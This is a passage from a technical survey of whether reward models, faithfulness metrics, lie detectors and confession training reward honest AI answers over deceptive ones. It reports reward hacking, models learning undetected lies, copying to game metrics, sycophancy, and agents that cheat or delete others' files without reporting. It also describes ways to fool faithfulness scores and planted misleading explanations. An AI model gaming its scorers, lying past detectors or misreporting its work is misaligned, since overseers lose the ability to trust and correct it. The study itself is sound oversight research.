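Feng and colleagues' results suggest that reversals are much more common than stable cycles. For each question, they calculated the smallest number of a judge's 30 verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, the average was 4.08. Contradictory verdicts on 25% of the 15 pairs account for at least 3.75 of those changes, which leaves only about a third of a change per question for all other inconsistencies, including cycles. There could be more cycles than this suggests, because the calculation settles each contradictory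 pair in whichever way best fits a ranking.

### Searching for the misranked pair

In all these tests, researchers chose the answers in advance, whereas an optimizer searches for the highest-scoring answers, including those that score highly by mistake. Suppose a reward model ranks a particular honest answer above 99.9% of the deceptive answers a system might write. If a test draws the deceptive answers at random, the expected pairwise accuracy is 99.9%, and the honest answer has a 99.7% chance of outscoring three deceptive ones. But if an optimizer tries 1,000 deceptive answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one outscores it.

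A larger test narrows this gap only slowly. Even if a reward model ranked the accurate answer first on all 475 factuality questions, and these were a random sample, its true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence.

The reward in *FactGRPO*, a method that trains language models to be factual, has this kind of weakness. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found filler claims in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that answers at length, and the *FactGRPO* reward rises with the number of filler claims. The reward also has a relevance term, but the factuality term outweighs it, so a model can raise its score by padding. Comparing accurate answers with inaccurate ones might not reveal this, because every claim in a padded answer can be true. Under such a reward, the deceptive refund answer could gain points by listing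 more of the tests that the program passed.

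## Tests of faithfulness metrics for explanations and summaries

Faithfulness metrics compare an explanation with how the model actually reached its output, or a summary with its source, so their scores should depend less on how persuasive the text sounds.

Suppose the refund system rejects a request because of the customer's postcode but says the reason is a missing receipt. The explanation is unfaithful, but it is deceptive only if the system knows the postcode was the reason and wants to mislead the customer. A system that is mistaken about how it works can honestly give an unfaithful explanation. Some explanations come from a separate program that highlights the words that seem to have influenced the model's output, and this program has no beliefs to misreport.

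A summary is faithful if its source supports every claim in it. A faithful summary can still be deceptive, like the table of passed tests in the original refund example.

### Three metrics, three winners

Many explanations pick out the features of an input that mattered most, such as certain words in a review. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output it gave on input x, and let R be the set of features that the explanation picks out. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common metrics:

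- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). If R is enough to support the output, the model's score hardly drops, so lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed). If the output depends on R, the score drops a lot, so higher is better.
- Infidelity = average of (predicted drop − actual drop)². This applies to explanations that give each feature a weight. The weights predict how far the score will drop when features change, and lower is better.

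Their appendix gives a numerical example with four features. Suppose the features are facts about a refund request (no receipt, a new account, a large amount and a foreign card), and the model gives the request a fraud score of 20. Removing one fact at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, in that order. With only two facts present, the score is 1 for no receipt and a new account, 7 for a new account and a large amount, 6 for a large amount and a foreign card, and 5 for no receipt and a foreign card. The table compares three explanations. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, R is the two facts with the largest weights.

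| Explanation | Weights | Top two facts | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | receipt, account | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | account, amount | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | amount, card | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A's weights equal the four drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. B gives the receipt a weight of 2 when the drop is 12, and is off by 1 on two other facts, so its infidelity is (10² + 1² + 1² + 0²)/4 = 25.5. But A's top two facts, the receipt and the account, produce a score of only 1 on their own, so A has the worst sufficiency, 20 − 1 = 19. C has the best comprehensiveness because removing its top two facts, the amount and the card, leaves only the receipt and the account.

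Each metric ranks a different explanation first, and infidelity and comprehensiveness rank the three explanations in opposite orders. This happens because the facts interact, so knowing the effect of removing one fact is not enough to predict the effect of removing two.

A total-order guarantee therefore depends on how the developer defines "faithful". If an explanation is faithful when its infidelity is below 10, then A is faithful and B and C are not. Infidelity ranks them correctly, but comprehensiveness ranks B and C above A. An optimum-only guarantee also depends on the definition, because the metrics disagree about which of the three is best.

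Such reversals also occur with real models. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give the example of a one-line film review and four explanations of why a model classified it as positive. Sufficiency ranked one of them last. A metric that counts how many important words one must delete to change the model's decision ranked the same explanation first. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found similar conflicts for networks that classify graphs. The terminology adds to the confusion, since papers often use one name for different quantities, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*

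Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single metric is correct in general, because calling an explanation "faithful" does not specify what the explanation means. Highlighting two facts could mean that the decision depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it. They suggest choosing a metric according to how people will use the explanation. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants all the principal reasons for the decision. The law is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve or correct their applications. In their analysis of one bank's proposed method for selecting reasons, these requirements justified some choices in the metric but left others open.

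### Pairs with a known answer

To compare metrics, Chan and colleagues defined a metric's diagnosticity as the share of pairs in which it ranks the more faithful explanation higher:

diagnosticity = P(metric ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Faithfulness metrics, like reward models, can be tested for pairwise accuracy, which is how often they score the better of two outputs higher. This requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful, and such pairs are hard to find. Chan and colleagues paired explanations from standard methods with ones that gave each word a random weight. They tested six metrics on two text classifiers and three datasets, with 8,000 pairs for each combination. Comprehensiveness was the most accurate metric, averaging 77% and 76% for the two classifiers, while sufficiency averaged 74% and 75%.

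The worst metric, at 8% and 10%, checks only whether deleting the most important word changes the model's decision. Deleting one word rarely changes it, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure.

Random explanations are easy to outrank, so a metric that ranks them too high in one pair out of four would probably do worse against plausible but false explanations. The test also assumes that the standard methods are usually more faithful than chance. It may favour comprehensiveness, because one of those methods deletes each word in turn and records the change in the model's confidence, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

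Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created harder pairs by editing what a model believes. Their framework, Causal Diagnosticity, works like this:

1. Choose a question, such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Make two edited versions of a model. One believes that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, so both answer no.
3. Write an explanation to match each belief.
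4. Apply the metric to both explanations of the first model's answer. The one that calls her a researcher should score higher.

In the main experiments, the edits were new facts in the model's prompt, and its parameters stayed the same. The tasks were fact checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the range and average of each metric's diagnosticity across the eight combinations of model and task.

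| Metric | What it checks | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, for reasoning before the answer | whether the same input words influence the reasoning and the answer | 32% | 94% | 56% |
| CC-SHAP, for explanations after the answer | the same, for the explanation | 35% | 90% | 55% |
| Paraphrasing | whether the answer stays the same after a rewording of the reasoning | 51% | 61% | 55% |
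| Adding mistakes | whether a planted mistake changes the answer | 41% | 60% | 51% |
| Filler tokens | whether replacing the reasoning with dots changes the answer | 27% | 82% | 49% |
| Early answering | whether cutting the reasoning short changes the answer | 29% | 75% | 46% |
| Simulatability | whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | under 1% | 8% | 2% |
| Counterfactual edits | whether the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

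The last two metrics produce scores so coarse that nearly every pair ties. The four metrics that alter the reasoning also originally gave yes-or-no results, but Zaman and Srivastava replaced these with the change in the answer's probability. On fact checks with Qwen, for example, the filler-tokens metric scored 82% in the new form and under 1% in the old one.

Even the improved metrics were unreliable. The filler-tokens metric, which did so well on fact checks with Qwen, scored 28% on the same task with Gemma. No metric was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions. Using larger versions of Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently improve the four metrics tested.

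The analogy results deserve less weight because the edits often seem to have failed on that task. In more than half of the pairs, the edited model predicted the supposedly faithful explanation less well than the unfaithful one. All the extreme results for CC-SHAP come from the analogy task. The edits worked almost perfectly on fact checks, where diagnosticity for written reasoning still ranged from 28% to 82%.

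A developer who used one of these metrics to reward honest reasoning would therefore often reward the wrong text. Part of the problem may be that several of the metrics test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, not whether the reasoning is accurate. A model that believes Rihanna is a researcher can answer "no" even if someone replaces its reasoning with dots, so the accurate explanation seems as unnecessary to the answer as the false one.

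### Optimal explanations that explain nothing

Research on graph neural networks raises doubts about even the best-scoring explanations. These networks classify graphs, such as molecules, in which the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. In a self-explaining version, an extractor selects part of the graph as the explanation, and a classifier predicts the label from that part alone. The explanation therefore appears faithful by design.

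In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) worked out which explanations minimize the training loss in several popular self-explainable GNNs. If the network is perfectly accurate and the extractor either fully keeps or fully drops each edge, the loss is always minimized by a "trivial explanation", the smallest part of the graph that gets the same label as the whole graph.

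Suppose the task is to say whether a graph has any edges, and the graph is a triangle. A single edge is then an optimal explanation. But one measure of faithfulness also requires necessity, meaning that changing the explanation should change the label. Deleting that edge leaves two others, so the label stays the same and the explanation scores zero, the lowest possible score. Only an explanation with all three edges scores above zero.

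It is not obvious which score ranks the right explanation best, because one edge is enough to prove the answer, but all three show everything that could have supported it.

In a more troubling case, the optimal explanation is unrelated to the task. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes graphs with varying numbers of red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node in every graph. The task is to determine whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor can count the nodes itself and select the violet node for "yes" or the green one for "no", so the classifier only has to map the selected node to an answer. The network is then always right and reaches the lowest possible loss, yet its explanation never includes a red or blue node.

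The researchers trained three kinds of network to give such explanations, then measured how many of the explanations each faithfulness metric rejected. One metric swaps the rest of the graph for part of another graph and checks whether the prediction changes. It rejected 99% of the false explanations for images of digits and for molecules, but at most 3% for the coloured graphs. Their own metric adds other parts of the graph back to the explanation in many combinations and reports the largest change in the prediction. It rejected at least 94% for digits and molecules, and about half for the coloured graphs. It can also reject faithful explanations, and it fails to reject explanations that mix relevant features with irrelevant ones.

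Ordinary training sometimes produced the same failure. One network classified digits with 87% accuracy, but its explanations highlighted background pixels. There is no evidence that these explanations were meant to mislead, but a developer could plant similar ones to hide a model's use of a protected attribute, such as race.

A developer can also raise a faithfulness score without changing the explanations. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both require running the model on texts with words missing. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a program that recognizes such texts and replaces the model's confidence with whatever value gives the best score. Complete texts still went to the original model, so its predictions and explanations stayed essentially the same. For one method of explaining film-review classifications, comprehensiveness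 rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Random explanations scored 0.65 with the program, higher than the 0.38 that the best genuine method scored without it.

### Why copying earns a high score

Metrics for summaries usually check one sentence at a time. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives an AI judge a typical rule, under which a sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially implies every factual claim in it. The judge must also count a sentence without factual content, such as "In summary", as faithful.

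A system can easily satisfy this rule by copying. It could summarize a test report by copying ten sentences about successful refunds in dollars and none about failed refunds in yen. The report fully supports each sentence, so this deceptive summary ties for the top score with an honest one that reports the failures accurately. Such a metric therefore offers at best the weakest of the five guarantees.

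Some metrics miss small factual errors in outputs that score below the best one. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025), researchers changed a few words in every sentence of summaries of long stories to introduce an error. Scores on ROUGE-L and BERTScore, two standard metrics that measure similarity to a reference summary, hardly fell, while scores on a metric designed to check facts fell sharply.

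Metrics that check a summary against its source can penalize harmless changes. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025), Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein rewrote summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers in seven ways that kept them accurate. Some of the changes shifted the scores of every one of the six metrics they tested. UniEval consistently mishandled statements rewritten with a logically equivalent negation, such as "did not fail" for "succeeded". AlignScore's scores fell sharply when the researchers paraphrased or shortened summaries of court judgments. MiniCheck's scores were the most stable, though negation affected them too. If rewording a faithful summary lowers its score enough, an unfaithful summary can outrank it.

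For long documents, Mujahid and colleagues scored each sentence by its best match among several retrieved passages, then averaged the scores. Padding can raise this kind of average. If a five-sentence summary averages 0.6, adding one copied sentence that scores 1 raises the average to 0.67, even if that sentence is irrelevant.

### Training against a faithfulness metric

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to raise such a score. The models wrote answers to questions from passages supplied with them, a task close to summarizing. The score was the share of an answer's sentences that an automatic checker found support for in the passages. If ρ is the share of sentences that the model copied, then

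score = support for original sentences + ρ × (support for copied sentences − support for original sentences)

In one dataset with human labels, the passages did not support 12.2% of original sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, a model that switched from copying nothing to copying everything would raise its score from 87.8% to 98.1% without getting any better at writing reliable original sentences.

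The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on one set of questions. Exact match measures whether the answers contain the expected facts.

| Training | Score | Copied text | Length | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 words | 0% | 27.6 |
| With a stronger KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8 |
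| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Reinforcement learning brought the score close to its maximum, but the answers became very short, consisted mostly of copied text and contained far fewer of the expected facts. With the KL penalty, copying stayed near its original level, but refusals more than doubled. The penalty for copying reduced it as intended, but the model refused to answer nearly two thirds of the questions. More of its sentences were also empty, meaning that the question alone was enough to support them, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

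Part of the problem is that standard reinforcement learning gives every sentence in an answer the same credit. Among the sentences whose probability it would have changed in samples from the untrained models, it would have reinforced 72% of the copied ones and 76% of those that were original, supported and informative.

Pham and colleagues propose a method that scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it itself, the passages support it and the question alone does not. All other sentences get zero. Every sentence that earns credit therefore outranks every copied, empty or unsupported one, as far as the checker can tell them apart. A drawback is that an exact quotation of the most important line in the source earns nothing.

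They tested the method with four models on five sets of questions. At the median, the error rate of the models' original sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported original sentences rose by 46%. Two AI judges rated the answers about as highly as the untrained models' answers, and higher than those from the other training methods.

A metric that scores every honest sentence above every deceptive one may not do the same for whole answers. For example, a summary that reports only the tests that passed can mislead by omission even though each of its sentences earns credit.

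Evaluations that focus on accuracy can overlook such omissions too. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) used an AI judge to compare pairs of summaries. The judge's output often included the objection that neither was informative enough, so the researchers instructed it to choose the more faithful one anyway.

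## Training against reward models and lie detectors

Selecting outputs by a score, or training against it, tends to expose the score's mistakes, including those that a test on fixed pairs would miss. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a reward model that scored 1,000 answers to a school mathematics question and ranked a wrong one first. A random pair of those answers includes that answer only 0.2% of the time, but best-of-1,000 selection always returns it.

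### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. Its verdict on the answers first improved and then worsened, while the small models' scores kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed these curves:

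best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the small reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most about log n − (n − 1)/n. So if quality peaked at n = 19, choosing the best of 8,100 answers would be no better than picking one at random.

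Larger reward models and more training data raised the true scores. A KL penalty did not improve the quality reached at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

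More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyze a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that no method can improve average quality by more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the maximum gain only from 5.2σ to 5.6σ. In their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in quality.

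### The hacking threshold

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study selection methods such as best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They define the hacking threshold as the amount of selection beyond which true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Their main theorem is that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so it can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline throughout. In the refund example with the rare documented answer, honesty under best-of-n follows the third pattern, declining at first and recovering only after hundreds of millions of draws.

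The theorem as stated covers any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose a scorer ranks a model's answers from lowest to highest, and the first 50% are honest, the next 40% deceptive, the next 9% honest and the top 1% deceptive. Best-of-n then returns an honest answer with probability

0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ

This is 59% at n = 1, 37% at n = 3, 71% at n = 25 and 13% at n = 200, so it changes direction twice. A developer who tested only up to n = 10 would wrongly conclude that selection always makes the results less honest. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

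If every honest output outranks every deceptive one, best-of-n sampling cannot become less honest as n grows. A fall in honesty therefore shows that the scorer does not rank all outputs this way, though its best-scoring output could still be honest.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 answers to a single prompt and used a score that matched true quality except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5%, ordinary best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, began to do worse at about n = 50, because 50 draws include at least one answer from the top 5% about 92% of the time. A softer rule, which usually but not always picks the highest-scoring answer, achieved about 10% higher true quality.

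They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, using between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as selection increased, and tuning the amount of selection avoided the fall. In others, the small model's scores consistently conflicted with true quality, and the best choice was not to select. Their tuning algorithm needs a sample of answers with known true quality, so using it for honesty would require reliable honesty labels.

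### Pessimistic reward models

Debate is one proposed remedy for reward hacking. Another is a pessimistic reward model, which lowers an answer's score when little evidence supports that score.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train an ordinary reward model further so that it still predicts the preferences in its training data but gives low scores, relative to ordinary answers, to the answers that best-of-n selects using its scores. Lowering a score that the data support would make the predictions worse, so the training mainly lowers scores that the data don't support.

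They tested the method on summaries written by a 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's summary to a human-written one after reinforcement learning with each reward model.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
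| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Pessimism prevented the collapse that occurred in ordinary training without the KL penalty. But the best result with pessimism was only 0.6 points above ordinary training with the penalty. The gain was larger for best-of-64, where the win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.2%.

Yu and colleagues apply pessimism without retraining the reward model. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. Its predictions are worse on unusual answers, so they subtract the prediction error from the score. They trained this network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on two harder sets. The table shows how often the answer selected from 512 samples was correct.

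| Test | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. In the example with 1,000 answers, the penalty moved the wrong answer from first place to 996th, probably because that answer lacked the required format. The penalty therefore measures how familiar an answer looks, which is only indirect evidence that the answer is correct.

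When deception is common, how well the data cover an answer is a poor guide to its honesty. Xu and colleagues' theorem guarantees results close to those of any best-of-n policy that the preference data cover well, but the documented refund answer appears once in a billion attempts, so the data would almost certainly not cover it. A pessimistic scorer might lower that answer's score and leave the much more common deceptive answer untouched. The top-scoring answer would then no longer be honest, and the answers below it would still be misranked.

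### Lie detectors in the training labels

Most of these experiments measured general quality or correctness. Preference learning with lie detectors tests honesty more directly, because the researchers can check each answer against facts the model has just read.

Cundy and Gleave assembled about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the facts in the conversation, whatever the model intended.

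Their lie detector is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples, using reliable labels, and then used it to help label the rest:

1. The detector checks each answer.
2. If it flags an answer, a careful reviewer recognizes any lie. Otherwise, a cheaper reviewer scores the answer and prefers lies to the truth.
3. The resulting scores are the ones given earlier: 2 points for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.
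4. A formula turns the two scores into a choice between the answers. An undetected lie beats the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected one about 12% of the time.

The reviewers are simulated, and the detector has no other role in training. Cundy and Gleave varied its detection rate, the KL penalty and the training method. They used either DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from the fixed pairs of answers, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and a reward model scores them.

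With GRPO, deception rose sharply as the detection rate fell, and models trained at rates below about 70% deceived in the great majority of their answers. With DPO, deception rose only gradually as detection got worse, and it stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The table shows three of the trained models.

| Training method | Detection rate during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
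|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The KL penalty had the largest effect when GRPO was used with a mediocre detector. At a detection rate of about 68%, deception fell towards zero as the penalty's weight increased, while weights below 0.05 led to undetected deception in about 90% of answers. The weight made much less difference at a detection rate of about 91%, and it had no significant effect with DPO.

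### What the penalty formula predicts

As calculated earlier, the truth outscores the average lie once the detector catches more than a third of lies. All three detectors in the table meet that condition, yet one of the models trained with them deceived in 93% of its answers.

The penalty must work even for the lie that is hardest to detect, so the average detection rate is the wrong one to use. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the best policy under their method is still to tell lies that escape detection.

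The KL formula shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose the starting model tells undetected lies 1% of the time and the truth otherwise, and the reward model reproduces the labelled scores exactly. A 1-point advantage multiplies the odds of an undetected lie by exp(1/β). Such lies would make up 2.7% of the trained model's answers with β = 1, and more than 99% with β = 0.1, the default weight in the study. These figures are rough because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers.

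The formula would therefore predict deception even with a very good detector, but GRPO with a 95% detection rate produced a mostly honest model. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to good detectors leaving few undetected lies in the training data, so the reward model doesn't learn to favour them. In line with this, they generally found more deception at the same detection rate with a stronger reward model that had access to the true scores.

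In these runs, the best policy under the labels was deceptive, but training did not always reach it. An optimum-only guarantee carries the opposite risk, that training will fail to reach the honest best output. But an honest result that depends on a weak reward model may not last as reward models improve.

### From 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models are harder to keep honest. They repeated the reinforcement learning experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion, at detection rates from 60% to 99%. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model ended with a KL divergence of about 0.15.

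Larger models deceived less at high detection rates. The trend was robust for Llama at detection rates of at least 80% and clear for Qwen at 90% and above. At a 99% detection rate, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest.

The researchers also measured how often each reward model scored an undetected lie above an honest answer. This is a pairwise ranking test focused on the type of deception that the labels reward. The correlation between this rate and the trained models' undetected deception ranged from 0.73 to 0.94 across the Qwen experiments and from 0.52 to 0.87 for Llama. These correlations are much stronger than those Shang and colleagues found between general ranking accuracy and training results. A ranking test may therefore predict training results well if it includes the deceptive answers that training is likely to produce.

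A second factor was how often the model told undetected lies just before reinforcement learning. In twelve of fourteen sets of experiments, the two factors had effects of statistically similar size. The KL formula contains the same two factors, the odds of deception before training and deception's advantage in score. These factors help explain why larger models did better. At detection rates up to 80%, larger reward models were more likely to favour undetected lies, but larger language models told fewer such lies before reinforcement learning, and the second effect outweighed the first.

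A simpler version of the method skips the careful review and rejects every flagged answer, so truthful answers also get −1 point when the detector flags them. This version produced about as much undetected deception as the original, even in a test where the detector caught 99% of lies but also flagged roughly half of all truthful answers. Truthful answers still score higher at those rates, averaging 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 points, while lies average 2 − 3 × 0.99 = −0.97.

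The original method would still require a careful review of each false alarm. False alarms increased sharply when the detector's training data differed from the data used to train the model. For example, detectors trained on the MASK honesty benchmark flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models at a 90% detection rate.

In both studies, every pair contains a truthful answer and a deceptive one. Real preference data also contain pairs of honest answers, one more useful than the other, and the deceptive answer's advantage varies from question to question. Neither study shows how the method performs when a deception is worth much more than one extra point.

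### Confessions scored only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early test of confessions, which are separate honesty reports. After the model answers a user, a message asks it to list the instructions the answer should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. The confession's score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

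OpenAI's researchers expect honesty to be the easiest way to score well, because giving a true account with evidence is generally easier than inventing a coherent false one that convinces the judge. If this is right, the best honest report the model can produce will outscore the best false one, so the method does not need every honest report to outrank every false one.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure counts all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations left unconfessed was higher. For example, it would be 8.8% if the model had broken an instruction in half the cases. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to genuine confusion, such as not noticing a mistake.

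In a more demanding experiment, a weak model judged both the main answers and the confessions. The main answers increasingly fooled the judge, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. The confessions became more accurate despite the weak judge, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its violations.

This result may not last, because honest reports score higher only while the judge is more likely to accept an admission than the best denial the model can produce. A more capable model might write better denials, and on some tasks the judge may have no evidence against a false one. If the judge always accepts both admissions and denials, they score the same, and the score doesn't favor confessing. The incentive to confess would also disappear if developers started penalizing the main answer for what the confession reveals. Even a perfect incentive cannot make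 a model report a violation it hasn't detected. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that it used relatively little computing power and data.

Models may be less forthcoming without such training. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on security tests in which five leading models took forbidden shortcuts. When the testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

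### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

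Adding a new signal can reverse a ranking. Suppose a candid answer gets 8 points from the main reward and 4 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4. The order changes when the weight of user ratings passes about 29%, even though each answer's two individual scores stay the same.

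OpenAI's testing did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but the trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that the new reward encouraged. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. The company has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a release.

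### Cheating in current models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates can differ greatly within one company.

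Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Not all cheating is deceptive in the sense used here, since an agent may break a rule openly.

An average can also hide which scenarios the cheating happens in. A rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. Such counts also include only the cheating that was detected. The UK's AI Security Institute, which used an AI monitor to find cheating in its own tests, treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some.

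Such observations show how a model behaves, but not which guarantee failed. If a model often cheats, the score used in training may have ranked cheating highest. Training may also have failed to find an honest solution that the score ranked highest. Or the score may have ranked every output correctly during training, and the model may have cheated on tasks that training did not cover. OpenAI came closer to diagnosing GPT-4o's sycophancy by identifying changes in the reward, but did not say whether the highest-scoring answers were sycophantic.

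A low rate of cheating is equally hard to interpret. Some of Cundy and Gleave's models were mostly honest even though the labels used to train them favoured undetected lies. A capable model may also rarely cheat because it can usually complete the task. To identify the cause, researchers would need to know how the training score ranked honest and deceptive answers and how often the model produced each kind before training.

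## Experiments with debate

The debate theorems describe play at or near an equilibrium, and experiments have to show whether real models get there. Researchers have measured three different things:

- **Judge accuracy:** how often a judge reaches the right verdict after reading a debate.
- **Honest win rate:** how often an honest debater beats a dishonest one of equal skill.
- **Effect of training:** whether a model becomes more honest when developers reward it for winning debates.

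Only the effect of training tests the equilibrium in the theorems. Researchers can measure the other two with any debaters, even ones far from playing their best.

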